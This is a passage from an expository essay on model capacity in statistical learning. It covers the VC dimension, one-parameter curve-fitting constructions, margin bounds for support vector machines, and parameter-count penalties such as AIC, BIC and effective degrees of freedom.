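Unlimited capacity also requires that the parameter a can be arbitrarily large. Yarotsky cites a general theorem that a formula built from arithmetic, logarithms, exponentials and sines has finite VC dimension if the argument of every sine stays within a bounded interval. We can estimate that dimension directly for the sine rule when a lies between 0 and 1,000 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. As a rises from 0 to 1,000, the label of any one point changes at most 319 times. Twelve points therefore go through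 at most 12 × 319 + 1 = 3,829 labellings, fewer than the 4,096 needed to shatter them, so the VC dimension is at most 11. It is at least 7, because the powers-of-two construction for seven points never needs a value of a above 255π, or about 801. By the same count, shattering 100 points between 0 and 1 would require values of a above 10²⁸.

### Fitting numbers instead of labels

A classifier has to match only one bit per point, but a single parameter can also match numerical outcomes to any chosen accuracy. Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester gave a formula that does this in *One parameter is always enough* (2018) and used it to draw an elephant. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the fit is only as close as the tolerance set in advance. Mother Jones' *How to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) omits both conditions and presents the formula as a precise fit to any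 set of points.

*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) explains how such a formula works, beginning with a cruder version. This version rescales the data to lie between 0 and 1, writes each value in binary, truncated to a fixed number of bits, and joins all the bits into one long binary fraction, α. Doubling α and dropping the whole-number part moves every bit one place to the left and discards the first. Repeating this step brings each data value to the front in turn.

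For example, α can store the three values 0.75, 0.3125 and 0.5625 with four bits each. In binary they are 0.1100, 0.0101 and 0.1001, and joining their digits gives α = 0.110001011001, which is 0.771728515625 in decimal. The first value is approximated by α itself, about 0.772. Multiplying α by 16 gives 12.34765625, and dropping the 12 leaves about 0.348 for the second value. Multiplying α by 256 gives 197.5625, and dropping the 197 leaves 0.5625 for the third. All three results are within 1/16 of the original values. With eight bits per value, the error would be less than 1/256.

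Dropping the whole-number part makes the function jump, and Boué wanted a smooth one. He replaced the doubling step by the logistic map, which turns z into 4z(1 − z). If z is sin²(2πα), then 4z(1 − z) is sin²(4πα), so one step of the logistic map does to z exactly what doubling does to α. The data are passed through the inverse of this sine formula before encoding, and the result is

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α),

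where τ is the number of bits per value, x = 0, 1, 2, … is the position of the value in the list, and α is now the parameter after the same change of variable. This function is smooth and has one fitted parameter. The worst-case error is 2π times larger than in the crude version, or about 0.025 with eight bits.

Boué used it to reproduce animal drawings, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. The length of α grows with the data. Fifty values at eight bits each need 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and a thousand values need about 2,400 digits. An ordinary 64-bit number can hold at most eight such values, so Boué had to use arbitrary-precision software.

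He also tested whether the fit predicts anything. He encoded 95 daily prices of the S&P 500 share index in a parameter of about 230 digits. The curve followed all 95 prices, but from the next day onwards its values were scattered randomly over the range of the earlier prices. This is to be expected, because after the bits that encode the data, the formula uses bits that have nothing to do with share prices. The class also contains functions that fit the 95 prices and continue correctly, since some longer α encodes the later prices as well, but the procedure does not favour them.

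The sine construction proves that a one-parameter class can have unlimited capacity. Boué's price example adds a fitted one-parameter model that has a tiny training error and no predictive value. The model fails because it combines that capacity with a fitting procedure that only copies the training data. Copying can fail in the same way when the VC dimension is finite. Burges's notebook classifier, for example, memorizes training labels like the earlier classifier, but it has room for only m of them, so its VC dimension is h = m.

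Boué's formula matches values only at whole numbers, but some formulas with few parameters can follow an entire curve. Yarotsky quotes one by Boshernitzan, which contains an integral and has four parameters that can be adjusted to bring it arbitrarily close to any continuous curve on any bounded interval. Yarotsky considers a different kind of formula "especially dangerous" for generalization. These formulas, which include certain small neural networks with sine units, can fit any finite training set arbitrarily closely but can hardly ever approximate the true curve between the points.

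### Many numbers hidden in one

An obvious objection is that all these constructions merely store the data in the digits of the parameter. Jin and Yuan dismiss Piantadosi's elephant as a form of encoding, in which the shape becomes a single number with hundreds or thousands of decimal places. They consider it meaningless for von Neumann's problem. Corfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that limiting the parameter's precision might rescue Popper's view. Boué himself says that α isn't really learned from the data, because it is the data in another form.

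The objection is correct, and it leads to a simple bound. If a model has p parameters and each is stored in b bits, there are only 2^(bp) ways to set them, so the class contains at most 2^(bp) functions. Shattering h points takes at least 2^h different functions, one for each labelling. Hence 2^h ≤ 2^(bp), and

h ≤ bp.

No class with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed precision can have an infinite VC dimension. Yarotsky gives the corresponding limit for numerical outcomes. A formula with p parameters of b bits each can match N arbitrary values of size up to M with accuracy ε only if N·log₂(M/ε) ≤ bp. For values up to 1 and an accuracy of 1/256, that requires eight bits per value, which is what Boué's crude encoding uses. His parameter is long because arbitrary data of that size cannot be stored in fewer bits.

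If a computer stores the sine rule's parameter a as a single 64-bit number, the class has at most 2⁶⁴ functions, and we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once, as in the earlier example with 10²⁰ functions. With 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% probability that no function in the class has a generalization gap above 0.05. A model with one ordinary stored number is therefore unlikely to badly overfit 10,000 examples. The mathematical sine rule has no such guarantee because the precision of a can grow with the sample, as Boué's software allows.

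With finite precision, the number of bits in the parameters limits capacity. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) write in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that capacity is then linear in the number of parameters. More exactly, p parameters of b bits each have a capacity of at most bp, and this limit grows in proportion to p when b is fixed. The number of parameters therefore gives an upper limit on capacity only when the precision is also known.

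The parameter count alone still does not measure capacity, because one can exchange parameters for precision. Fifty parameters of eight bits and one parameter of 400 bits can store the same fifty values. More conventional models allow this exchange too. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) studies networks whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that such a network can reproduce the labels of any N points that keep a minimum distance from one another with only about √N parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The network projects the points onto a line and divides them into groups. It stores the positions of each group in one long whole number and the labels in another, and its later layers extract the bits. Each weight needs about √N bits, so the total is again about N bits. For a million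 points, this means roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each. The paper also proves that long weights are necessary whenever the number of parameters is well below the number of points.

Two models with the same number of parameters can have very different VC dimensions, even at equal precision. The rule "1 if z is at least a, else 0" has one parameter, like the sine rule. As *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains, it cannot label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0, so h = 1. If a is stored in 64 bits in both rules, the threshold rule still has h = 1. The sine rule shatters 64 points when those bits encode the labels in the powers-of-two construction, and 64 is the most that the bound allows.

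Even with unlimited precision, the number of parameters can still limit capacity if the class must shatter every set of k points in general position, rather than just some set of k points. General position rules out special coincidences, such as three points on a line. Yarotsky reports a theorem by Sontag that shattering every such set takes at least (k − 1)/2 parameters for a broad group of formulas closely related to those with a finite VC dimension. A model of this kind with ten parameters can do it for at most 21 points. The theorem does not cover the sine rule because the argument of its sine is unbounded.

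The count of bits can also be far too high. For a linear classifier with n inputs and b bits per parameter, the ceiling is b(n + 1), but h never exceeds n + 1 however large b becomes, because extra digits only move the boundary by tiny amounts and do not let it bend. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, counting the functions that 101 parameters of 64 bits each can express gives an allowed gap of 0.47, which is almost vacuous, while the VC bound gives 0.25.

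## How a model with very many parameters can have small capacity

Adding parameters to a model does not increase its capacity if the set of functions it can represent stays the same. In the earlier example, splitting the slope of a line into a sum of three parameters gave no new functions, and replacing a weight with a product of ten parameters gives none either. If we replace every weight of a linear classifier with 100 inputs this way and keep its constant as a single parameter, the classifier has 1,001 parameters, but its VC dimension is still 101.

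That case is trivial because multiplying out the products removes the extra parameters. Vapnik's main example has no redundant parameters. He keeps every weight of a flat boundary and limits capacity by requiring the boundary to stay a minimum distance from the data.

### Why a wide margin limits the labellings

We can write a linear classifier's weighted sum as w·x + b, where w is the list of its n weights. If we scale the weights so that the length of w (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 1, the size of w·x + b is the distance from x to the boundary. Vapnik considers classifiers that answer + if w·x + b is at least Δ, answer − if it is at most −Δ, and give no answer in the strip between. To shatter a set of points, such classifiers need, for every labelling, a boundary that stays at least Δ away from every point. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius R, then

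h ≤ min(R²/Δ², n) + 1.

In a disc of radius 1, the best set of three points is an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Its height is 1.5, so a line that separates one corner from the other two can keep a distance of at most 0.75 from all three. For Δ up to 0.75, h is therefore 3, as it is for lines with no margin. For Δ between 0.75 and 1 it is 2, because only the two ends of a diameter are far enough apart. (Vapnik's formula is slightly off here. At Δ = 0.75 it gives 2.78, which would rule out three points. Burges rounds R²/Δ² up to a whole number, which gives 3.)

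The general argument compares averages. Suppose the ball contains an even number k of points, half labeled + and half labeled −. If a boundary keeps every point at least Δ away on its proper side, the average of the + points and the average of the − points are at least 2Δ apart. But if we split the points into halves at random, the expected squared distance between the two averages is at most 4R²/(k − 1), so some split brings them within 2R/√(k − 1) of each other. The classifiers can produce that split only if 2R/√(k − 1) is at least 2Δ, which means that k is at most R²/Δ² + 1.

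With R = 1 and Δ = 0.1, any set of 102 points can be split into two groups whose averages are at most 2/√101 ≈ 0.199 apart. A margin of 0.1 requires the averages to be at least 0.2 apart, so no set of 102 points can be separated in every possible way with that margin, and h is at most 101. The argument doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so this bound is the same for a thousand inputs and for a billion. Burges's formulas also show that 101 points can only just be separated in every way with this margin if they are placed at the corners of the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, so h is exactly 101 whenever there are at least 100 inputs.

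With this h and 10,000 examples, the VC bound allows a gap of 0.25, compared with 0.63 for boundaries with 1,000 inputs and no margin.

Having many dimensions makes it easy to separate the data, but not with a wide margin. Suppose that 10,000 examples all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, which takes at least 10,000 dimensions. A flat boundary can then reproduce any labels, even random ones. But if half the labels are + and half are −, the widest possible margin is 0.01, and R²/Δ² is 10,000, as large as the number of examples. A margin of 0.1 on 10,000 examples therefore reflects a property of the data, and random labels would be very unlikely to produce it in this arrangement.

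### Support vector machines

A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin. It rescales the weights so that w·x + b is at least 1 on every + example and at most −1 on every − example. The margin is then 1/|w|, where |w| is the length of w, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. The computer minimizes |w|² subject to one linear condition per example, a standard problem in which any local minimum is also the global minimum. For examples that no boundary separates, *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) allows some to break their conditions but adds a penalty for doing so. A constant C sets the size of the penalty.

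A flat boundary in the space of the original inputs is often too simple, so the machine computes new inputs from the old ones. For curved boundaries of degree 2, the new inputs are the n original inputs, their n squares and the n(n − 1)/2 products of two different inputs. A picture of 256 pixels gives 33,152 new inputs. For degree 4 or 5 and 200 original inputs, Vapnik estimates that there are about a billion.

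The computer never has to store these numbers. The best w is a weighted sum of training examples, so both fitting and prediction need only inner products between pairs of examples (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). A short formula gives these inner products. For example, if there is one original input x and the new inputs are 1, √2·x and x², the inner product for two examples x and z is 1 + 2xz + x²z², which equals (1 + xz)². For n inputs and degree d, the formula is (1 + x·z)^d. This kind of formula is called a kernel, and some kernels correspond to infinitely many new inputs.

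Many training examples have a coefficient of zero in the sum for w. The others, called support vectors, lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it. Deleting any other example would not move the boundary, so one can store the fitted machine as one coefficient per support vector, plus a constant. This makes the number of parameters ambiguous again, because the same boundary has perhaps a billion weights but no more coefficients than there are training examples.

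Vapnik and Chervonenkis had developed the widest-margin boundary by 1965, and other Soviet researchers had used kernels in 1964, but Boser, Guyon and Vapnik did not combine the two into the support vector machine until 1992. Vapnik thinks this could have happened in the early 1970s, and he attributes the delay to researchers' reluctance to give up Occam's razor.

### Handwritten digits

Vapnik's best evidence comes from handwritten digits that the U.S. Postal Service collected from real zip codes. The data set had 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images, each 16 × 16 pixels. His colleagues at AT&T trained ten machines, each to tell one digit from the other nine, and assigned each image to the digit whose machine gave the largest output. They did this with polynomial kernels of each degree from 1 to 7.

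| Degree | Dimension according to Vapnik | Distinct terms | Support vectors per machine | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 282 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 33,000 | 33,152 | 227 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁶ | 274 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 10⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 321 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 10¹² | 9.7 × 10⁹ | 374 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 377 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 422 | 4.5% |

Vapnik's dimensions for the higher degrees are too large, apparently because they count the same product of pixels once for every ordering of those pixels. The third column counts each product once, and by that count the degree-7 boundary still has about two billion weights for every training image.

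The linear machines misclassified 340 training images and the degree-2 machines only four. From degree 3 on, the machines interpolated the training data, making no errors on it. Between degree 3 and degree 7, test error rose from 4.0% to 4.5%, or from 80 images to 90, which is hardly more than chance variation in a test set of this size. It should have risen steeply if the number of weights determined overfitting. For comparison, the best ordinary two-layer neural network had an error of 5.9%, a five-layer network designed for the task 5.1%, and people 2.5%.

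These results show that a huge number of weights need not cause overfitting. It is less clear whether a small VC dimension explains the success. Vapnik estimated h for each machine as R²/Δ², with both numbers computed from the training data. For each digit, he then chose the degree from 2 to 7 that gave the lowest estimate. The chosen estimates range from 101 for the digit 1 to 1,445 for the digit 8, which is tiny compared with the number of weights but not with the 7,300 examples. With η = 0.05, the VC bound allows a gap of 0.29 for h = 101 and 0.56 for h = 530, the second-lowest of the ten estimates. The bound is therefore vacuous for nine of the ten digits, although the machines were wrong on only 0.5% to 1.5% of the test images.

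The estimates were more useful for choosing the degree. For five of the ten digits, the chosen machine had the fewest test errors of all the degrees considered, or tied for the fewest, and for the other five it made one to three more errors than the best. The chosen machines made 184 errors in total, the same as using degree 4 for every digit, while using degree 7 for every digit would have given 225. Choosing by the estimates therefore did as well as the best single degree without using the test set, although most choices would have done nearly as well on this problem.

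Burges found the same pattern in a larger set of digits, with 10,000 training and 60,000 test images. He used a kernel with one adjustable parameter, its width. The VC bound was about 100 times the test error, but both were lowest at the same width in the case he plotted. For the digits 2 to 9, minimizing the bound gave a width parameter (σ²) within a factor of two of the best one. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

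### The drug-discovery contest

Vapnik's 2005 article describes a 2001 contest to predict which molecules bind to thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, using data from DuPont Pharmaceuticals. Each molecule had 139,351 yes-or-no features, but there were only 1,909 training examples and 634 test examples. Vapnik reports an accuracy of 68.1% for the winner and 74.5% for a support vector machine in the usual "inductive" mode, which learns a rule from the training examples alone. He reports 82.3% in "transductive" mode, where the method also sees the test molecules without their labels.

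The study he cites, *Feature selection and transduction for prediction of molecular bioactivity for drug design* (Weston, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2003), reports that a support vector machine trained on all 139,351 features, or 73 per example, scored 50%, no better than chance. The 74.5% came from machines that used only eight features, so it does not show success with 73 features per example. Those eight were selected beforehand because they occurred in molecules that bind and hardly ever in the others. With them, a nearest-neighbour method also scored 74.5%, as did an untrained rule that predicts binding if any of the eight is present. The support vector machine reached that score only after a search for the threshold that did best on the test set. With 40 features, its score fell to 55.2%.

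Because only 42 of the training molecules bind, each percentage is the average of two success rates, one for molecules that bind and one for those that don't. Always predicting "does not bind" would be right for 76% of the test molecules but would score 50%. The winner, who scored 68.4% rather than 68.1%, cut the number of features even further. *KDD Cup 2001 Report*, by Cheng, Hatzis and colleagues, describes how he reduced them to about 200 and then built five candidate models with between two and twelve features. He picked a simple one with four, and after the contest he found that the more complex candidates had overfitted.

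So, if anything, the DuPont data favour the old advice to use few features. But they are a poor test of VC theory, because chemists used the training results to design the test molecules, so the two sets do not come from the same distribution. Weston and colleagues, who already knew how the contest had ended, emphasize how different the two sets look.

### The margin is known only afterwards

The VC bound applies to a class chosen before the data are seen. A flat boundary's margin is measured from the training examples, so the set of boundaries with a margin of at least 0.1 depends on the sample. The class of all flat boundaries can be chosen in advance, but it has h = n + 1, or infinite h for some kernels. For this reason, Burges calls the original argument for support vector machines flawed, and he cites Vapnik's own book on this point.

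He adds that Vapnik's classifiers assign no label to new inputs inside the strip, but a real classifier has to. If it labels them all +, it is an ordinary linear classifier whose boundary has moved by Δ, and h goes back to n + 1. Counting every such input as an error also raises h above the margin bound. The bound holds if every input in the strip or outside the ball counts as correct, but then the theorem applies to a classifier that nobody uses.

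Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, examined the proofs in Vapnik's 1998 book. He found that the main theorem assumes a "working sample", meaning that the inputs to be classified later must be available, without labels, alongside the training data. A later theorem in the book drops this condition, and Mount found no proof that dropping it is justified.

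One of Vapnik's results avoids the difficulty because it does not use a class of functions. Suppose we remove one of l training examples, retrain the machine, and test it on the example we removed. If that example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move, and the machine classifies the example correctly. Errors can therefore occur only on support vectors. Averaged over training sets, the true risk of a machine trained on l − 1 examples is at most the average number of support vectors divided by l, and also at most the average of R²/Δ² divided by l.

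For the digits, the support-vector version works much better than the VC bound. At degree 3 there were 274 support vectors per machine, which suggests a ceiling of 3.8%, while the actual error per machine averaged 1.0%. The margin version, with Vapnik's ten estimates, gives a ceiling of about 12% on average, which is higher than the 10% error rate of answering "no" every time. Both results concern the average over many training sets, so neither guarantees anything for one trained machine. Burges had found no practical use for the support-vector version. He had seen many cases where the error rose while the number of support vectors fell, and in his digit experiment the ceiling was lower than the VC bound but did not help to choose the width.

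### Repairing the argument

To get a guarantee for a single trained machine, one can include the margin in the measure of error instead of in the definition of the class. The class is then all functions f(x) = w·x with |w| at most 1, which one can fix before seeing the data. A training example counts as correct only if f(x) has the right sign and an absolute value of at least Δ.

The ordinary VC dimension of this class is not useful here because it does not depend on the size of f(x). The fat-shattering dimension does. A class of numerical functions fat-shatters k points at scale γ if one can assign a level to each point such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at every + point and at least γ below it at every − point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest such k. For the class just described, with inputs in a ball of radius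 R, it is at most R²/γ², again whatever the number of inputs. The proof is almost the same as before: for every labelling, the sum of the + points minus the sum of the − points must have a length of at least kγ, but with random labels its typical length is at most R√k.

The ghost-sample argument then works with a change. If a function has margin Δ on the training sample, altering its values by less than Δ/2 cannot turn any of those correct answers into an error. The proof can treat functions that differ by so little as one function, and a finite fat-shattering dimension keeps the number of really different functions small. (A margin does not rescue the sine rule. On rationally independent points, sin(az) can come as close as one likes to 1 or −1 in any pattern, so its fat-shattering dimension is infinite at every scale below 1.)

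The margin must still be chosen before seeing the data, unless the bound is loosened to allow for choosing it afterwards. *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett, Williamson and Anthony, 1998) shows how to do this. It ranks functions by "luckiness", a property, such as a wide margin, that only some samples allow. The proof requires that luckiness on the training sample reliably predicts luckiness on the training and ghost samples together. For margins, one divides the permitted probability of failure among a list of possible margins, then uses the widest one that the data allow. With no training errors, the bound on true risk is of order (R²/Δ²)(ln l)²/l. Burges, who knew an earlier version, complained that such bounds were much looser than the VC bounds, which were already very loose.

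Better proofs have since removed most of that looseness. The textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar gives a version for boundaries through the origin and a Δ fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − η, the true risk is at most the share of training examples that fall short of the margin, plus 2R/(Δ√l) + √(ln(1/η)/(2l)). For R = 1, Δ = 0.1, 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the added terms total 0.21, slightly less than the 0.25 from the flawed argument. This bound holds for any number of inputs.

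Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio (2000), in *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines*, respond to papers claiming that support vector machines could not be justified using classes fixed in advance. They fix a sequence of function classes in advance, each with a larger limit on a norm that takes the place of |w| when a kernel is used. They measure error with the soft-margin loss, which is zero if an example meets its margin condition and otherwise grows with the shortfall. This loss is at least 1 whenever the predicted label is wrong, so an upper bound on the expected loss also bounds the error rate. Each class has finite capacity at every scale, even when the kernel corresponds to infinitely many inputs, so structural risk minimization can choose among the classes. In practice, a support vector machine minimizes the training loss plus a constant λ times the squared norm, so choosing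 λ takes the place of choosing a class.

Vapnik was right that the number of weights does not measure the capacity of a support vector machine with an infinite-dimensional kernel, but the VC dimension of the class does not measure it either. Evgeniou and colleagues point out that for numerical functions, a finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for uniform convergence under every distribution. Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler had proved in 1997 that the exact condition, for functions with bounded values, is a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. A guarantee can therefore hold for such a machine even if its VC dimension is infinite.

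### The size of the weights

The margin of a support vector machine is 1/|w|, so widening the margin is the same as shrinking the weights. Peter Bartlett extended this idea to neural networks in a 1998 paper whose subtitle states the result: *the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network*. Earlier theory had suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, but people were successfully training networks with far fewer examples than that.

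Bartlett considers a network with n inputs and one layer of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a smooth step. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. For every unit, the sizes of its weights add up to at most A. With m training examples, and leaving out factors that grow only logarithmically with A and m, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most

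an error estimate from the training data + A³√((ln n)/m).

The estimate is low when the network labels the training examples correctly with outputs well away from zero. This condition is needed because shrinking all the output weights reduces A without changing any label.

The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. The network's output is A times a weighted average of hidden units, some with their signs reversed. If about A²/ε² of these units are drawn at random in proportion to their weights, A times their average comes within about ε of the full output, just as a modest opinion poll comes close to the average of a large population. At that accuracy, a much smaller network can therefore do nearly everything that a network with a million hidden units and small output weights can.

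Bartlett suggested that this might explain why large networks generalize, and that it supports two common ways of keeping weights small, penalizing their size and stopping training early. However, the second term of the bound grows quickly with A. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, it is 0.03 for A = 1, 0.21 for A = 2 and 0.71 for A = 3, even without the omitted factors. Doubling A multiplies the term by eight, and offsetting that takes 64 times as many examples. Later researchers derived similar bounds for networks with many layers. These bounds multiply together the sizes of the weights in successive layers.

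## When a parameter count gives the right penalty and when it does not

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the capacity of the sine rule or a wide-margin boundary, but it gives exactly the right penalty on average in least-squares regression with a fixed list of predictors. The proof is short, and in it n is again the number of examples and p is the number of coefficients.

### Why counting works in linear regression

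Suppose each outcome is a fixed true value plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². We can picture the n outcomes as one point in n-dimensional space. The noise moves this point away from the true values, with an average squared displacement of σ² along each of n perpendicular directions. A least-squares fit with p non-redundant predictors can move freely in p of these directions, so it fits all of the noise in those directions and none of the noise in the other n − p.

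The noise that the fit follows no longer counts as training error, which lowers the sum of squared errors by pσ² on average. But this noise is now part of the fitted values. If we drew new outcomes at the same inputs, it would raise the sum of squared errors by pσ². Dividing by n, training error understates the error on new outcomes at the same inputs by

2σ²p/n on average.

The argument holds even if the linear formula is wrong, because any part of the truth that the formula cannot express adds equally to both errors. In *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013) credit Colin Mallows with turning this result into a method in 1973. His method is to add 2σ²p/n to each candidate's training error and choose the candidate with the lowest sum.

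In the earlier example with ten coin tosses, σ² = 1 and n = 10:

| | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Training error | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Average gap, 2σ²p/n | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Sum | 1.39 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Expected error on new outcomes at the same inputs | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.00 |

Mallows's method rejects the degree-9 curve but ranks the cubic slightly above the straight line, even though the line predicts better. The penalty is correct only on average over many runs of tosses, and in this run the noise happened to look somewhat like a cubic.

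The formula also does not give the error at new inputs. If the predictors are normally distributed, the linear formula is correct and there is no constant term, the expected squared error on a new example is σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1). With 100 examples and 5 predictors, this is 1.05σ², the same as at the old inputs. With 50 predictors it is 2.02σ², compared with 1.50σ² at the old inputs, and with 90 it is 11σ², compared with 1.90σ². In *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) accordingly regard the count as justified for linear models only when there are fewer parameters than examples and all directions in the data contribute about equally.

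### AIC and BIC

Hirotugu Akaike extended the argument to models fitted by maximum likelihood, and Gideon Schwarz derived a different penalty in 1978. If L is the highest probability (or probability density) that any setting of the k parameters gives to the observed data, their criteria are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n,

and one chooses the model with the lowest value.

The reasoning behind AIC resembles the regression argument. In a large sample, the maximized log-likelihood, ln L, exceeds the log-likelihood of the true parameter values by k/2 on average, because fitting k parameters also fits some of the noise. On new data of the same size, the fitted values do worse than the true ones by another k/2 on average. ln L therefore overstates the fit to new data by about k, which becomes AIC's penalty of 2k on the scale of −2 ln L.

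BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters. As the sample size n grows, the range of values for one parameter that fit about as well as the best value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With k parameters, the share of the prior in this region shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/2), and −2 times the logarithm of this factor is BIC's penalty, k ln n. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, give three conditions for this calculation: parameter values far from the best fit must contribute almost nothing, the log-likelihood near the best fit must be close to quadratic, and the prior must be nearly constant there.

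Information theory gives the same leading term. Minimum description length prefers the model that allows the shortest description of the data. Its simplest version encodes each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits. *Predictability, complexity and learning* derives a similar logarithmic term from the information that past observations carry about future ones, with a coefficient proportional to the number of parameters.

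The parameter count k is therefore the right penalty if four conditions hold:

- The sample is large compared with k.
- Different parameter values give different distributions, so the parameters are identifiable.
- The likelihood is smooth and has a single peak that is close to quadratic.
- The analyst chose the model without looking at the data.

AIC also requires a model class that contains the true distribution or a close approximation to it. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) calls a model regular if its parameters are identifiable and its likelihood surface curves downwards in every direction, and singular otherwise.

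Small samples are the easiest violation to correct. For normal linear regression with unknown noise variance, Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai showed in 1989 that the penalty 2k should become 2kn/(n − k − 1), where k counts the variance as a parameter. With 20 examples and 5 parameters, the penalty is 14.3 instead of 10.

AIC and BIC can disagree even when all the conditions hold, because they serve different purposes. If we treat the noise in the coin-toss example as normal with variance 1, AIC favors the cubic (13.4, against 13.9 for the line) and BIC favors the line (14.5, against 14.7 for the cubic). If the noise were normal with known variance, AIC would favor the cubic over the true line in 13.5% of samples, whatever the sample size n. BIC would do so in a fraction 1/n of samples, so it would almost always choose the line when n is large. Drton and Plummer point out that many other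 penalties would also choose the right model in large samples, so this property alone doesn't justify BIC's formula.

### The cost of searching

Analysts often use the data to decide which predictors to include. Northeastern University's *Complexity of models*, a set of lecture notes, warns that the penalties for a given number of terms hold only if the terms are fixed beforehand. To measure the cost of choosing them, we need a definition that depends on what the fitting procedure does, whatever the formula looks like. Bradley Efron gave one in 1986. If yᵢ is an observed outcome and ŷᵢ is its fitted value, then

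effective number of parameters = [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)] / σ².

The covariances measure how the outcomes and fitted values would vary together if we kept the inputs, drew new noise many times and refitted the model each time. They are large if the fitted values follow the outcomes closely.

This is the right quantity because, for any fitting procedure, the average squared error on a new outcome is σ² plus the average squared distance between the fitted and true values. The average squared training error is lower by 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), because the fitted value is pulled towards the outcome it was fitted to. Training error therefore understates the error on new outcomes by 2σ²/n times the effective number of parameters, which is p for least squares with fixed predictors.

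The Northeastern notes calculate the effective number of parameters for some other methods. Predicting the average outcome everywhere has one effective parameter, and reproducing every outcome exactly has n. Averaging the k nearest training outcomes, with each example counted among its own neighbours, has n/k. With 1,000 examples and 10 neighbours, that is 100 effective parameters for a method that fits no coefficients. By the same measure, Boué's one-parameter curve through 95 share prices has about 95. *Mathematical details*, a supplement on the capacity of cognitive models, says that nonlinear models generally have fewer degrees of freedom than parameters, but this curve is an exception.

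Now suppose we have 100 predictors at right angles to one another, all unrelated to the outcome, and we keep the one that fits best. The final model has one coefficient. If each predictor has length 1, its least-squares coefficient is a normal random number with mean zero and variance σ². Including a predictor lowers the sum of squared errors by the square of its coefficient, so we choose the predictor with the largest square. The sum of yᵢŷᵢ over the sample equals this square. Since the true values are all zero, the effective number of parameters is the expected value of this sum divided by σ², which is the expected maximum of 100 squared standard normal numbers, about 7.7. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, attributes to Jianming Ye the general rule that keeping the best k predictors gives an effective number of parameters equal to the expected sum of the k largest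 squares.

Because of this undercount, AIC and BIC often accept noise predictors that were chosen by a search. With known noise variance, AIC adds a predictor if it lowers the sum of squared errors by more than 2σ². One noise predictor chosen in advance passes this test 16% of the time, while the best of 100 fails it less than once in ten million samples. BIC's penalty is larger, but with 1,000 examples the best of 100 noise predictors still passes 58% of the time. A penalty that accounted for the search would be about 15.4σ². The eight features that Weston and colleagues used for the thrombin data were likewise selected from 139,351, and the number eight does not reflect that search.

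Tibshirani derives how many effective parameters the search adds. With 100 perpendicular noise predictors and a fixed penalty on each one included, the search adds the most when the procedure keeps about 32 predictors on average. It then adds about 48 effective parameters to those 32. But if ten of the predictors have very strong effects and the procedure keeps ten, the search adds almost none, because the procedure selects the same ten every time. The search can also add many when predictors are correlated. In a simulation with 20 examples and 10 predictors, subsets with slightly fewer than three coefficients on average had about nine effective parameters.

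### Shrinkage

Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. If the predictors are perpendicular and predictor j has squared length sⱼ², ridge regression multiplies that predictor's least-squares coefficient by the fraction sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ). The effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions. For three predictors with squared lengths 100, 10 and 1, and λ = 10, the fractions are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the model has three coefficients but 1.5 effective parameters.

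The penalty doesn't remove any function from the model class, so the VC dimension of the corresponding linear classifiers is the same for every λ. The effective number of parameters falls because the penalty makes the fitted function less sensitive to the training data.

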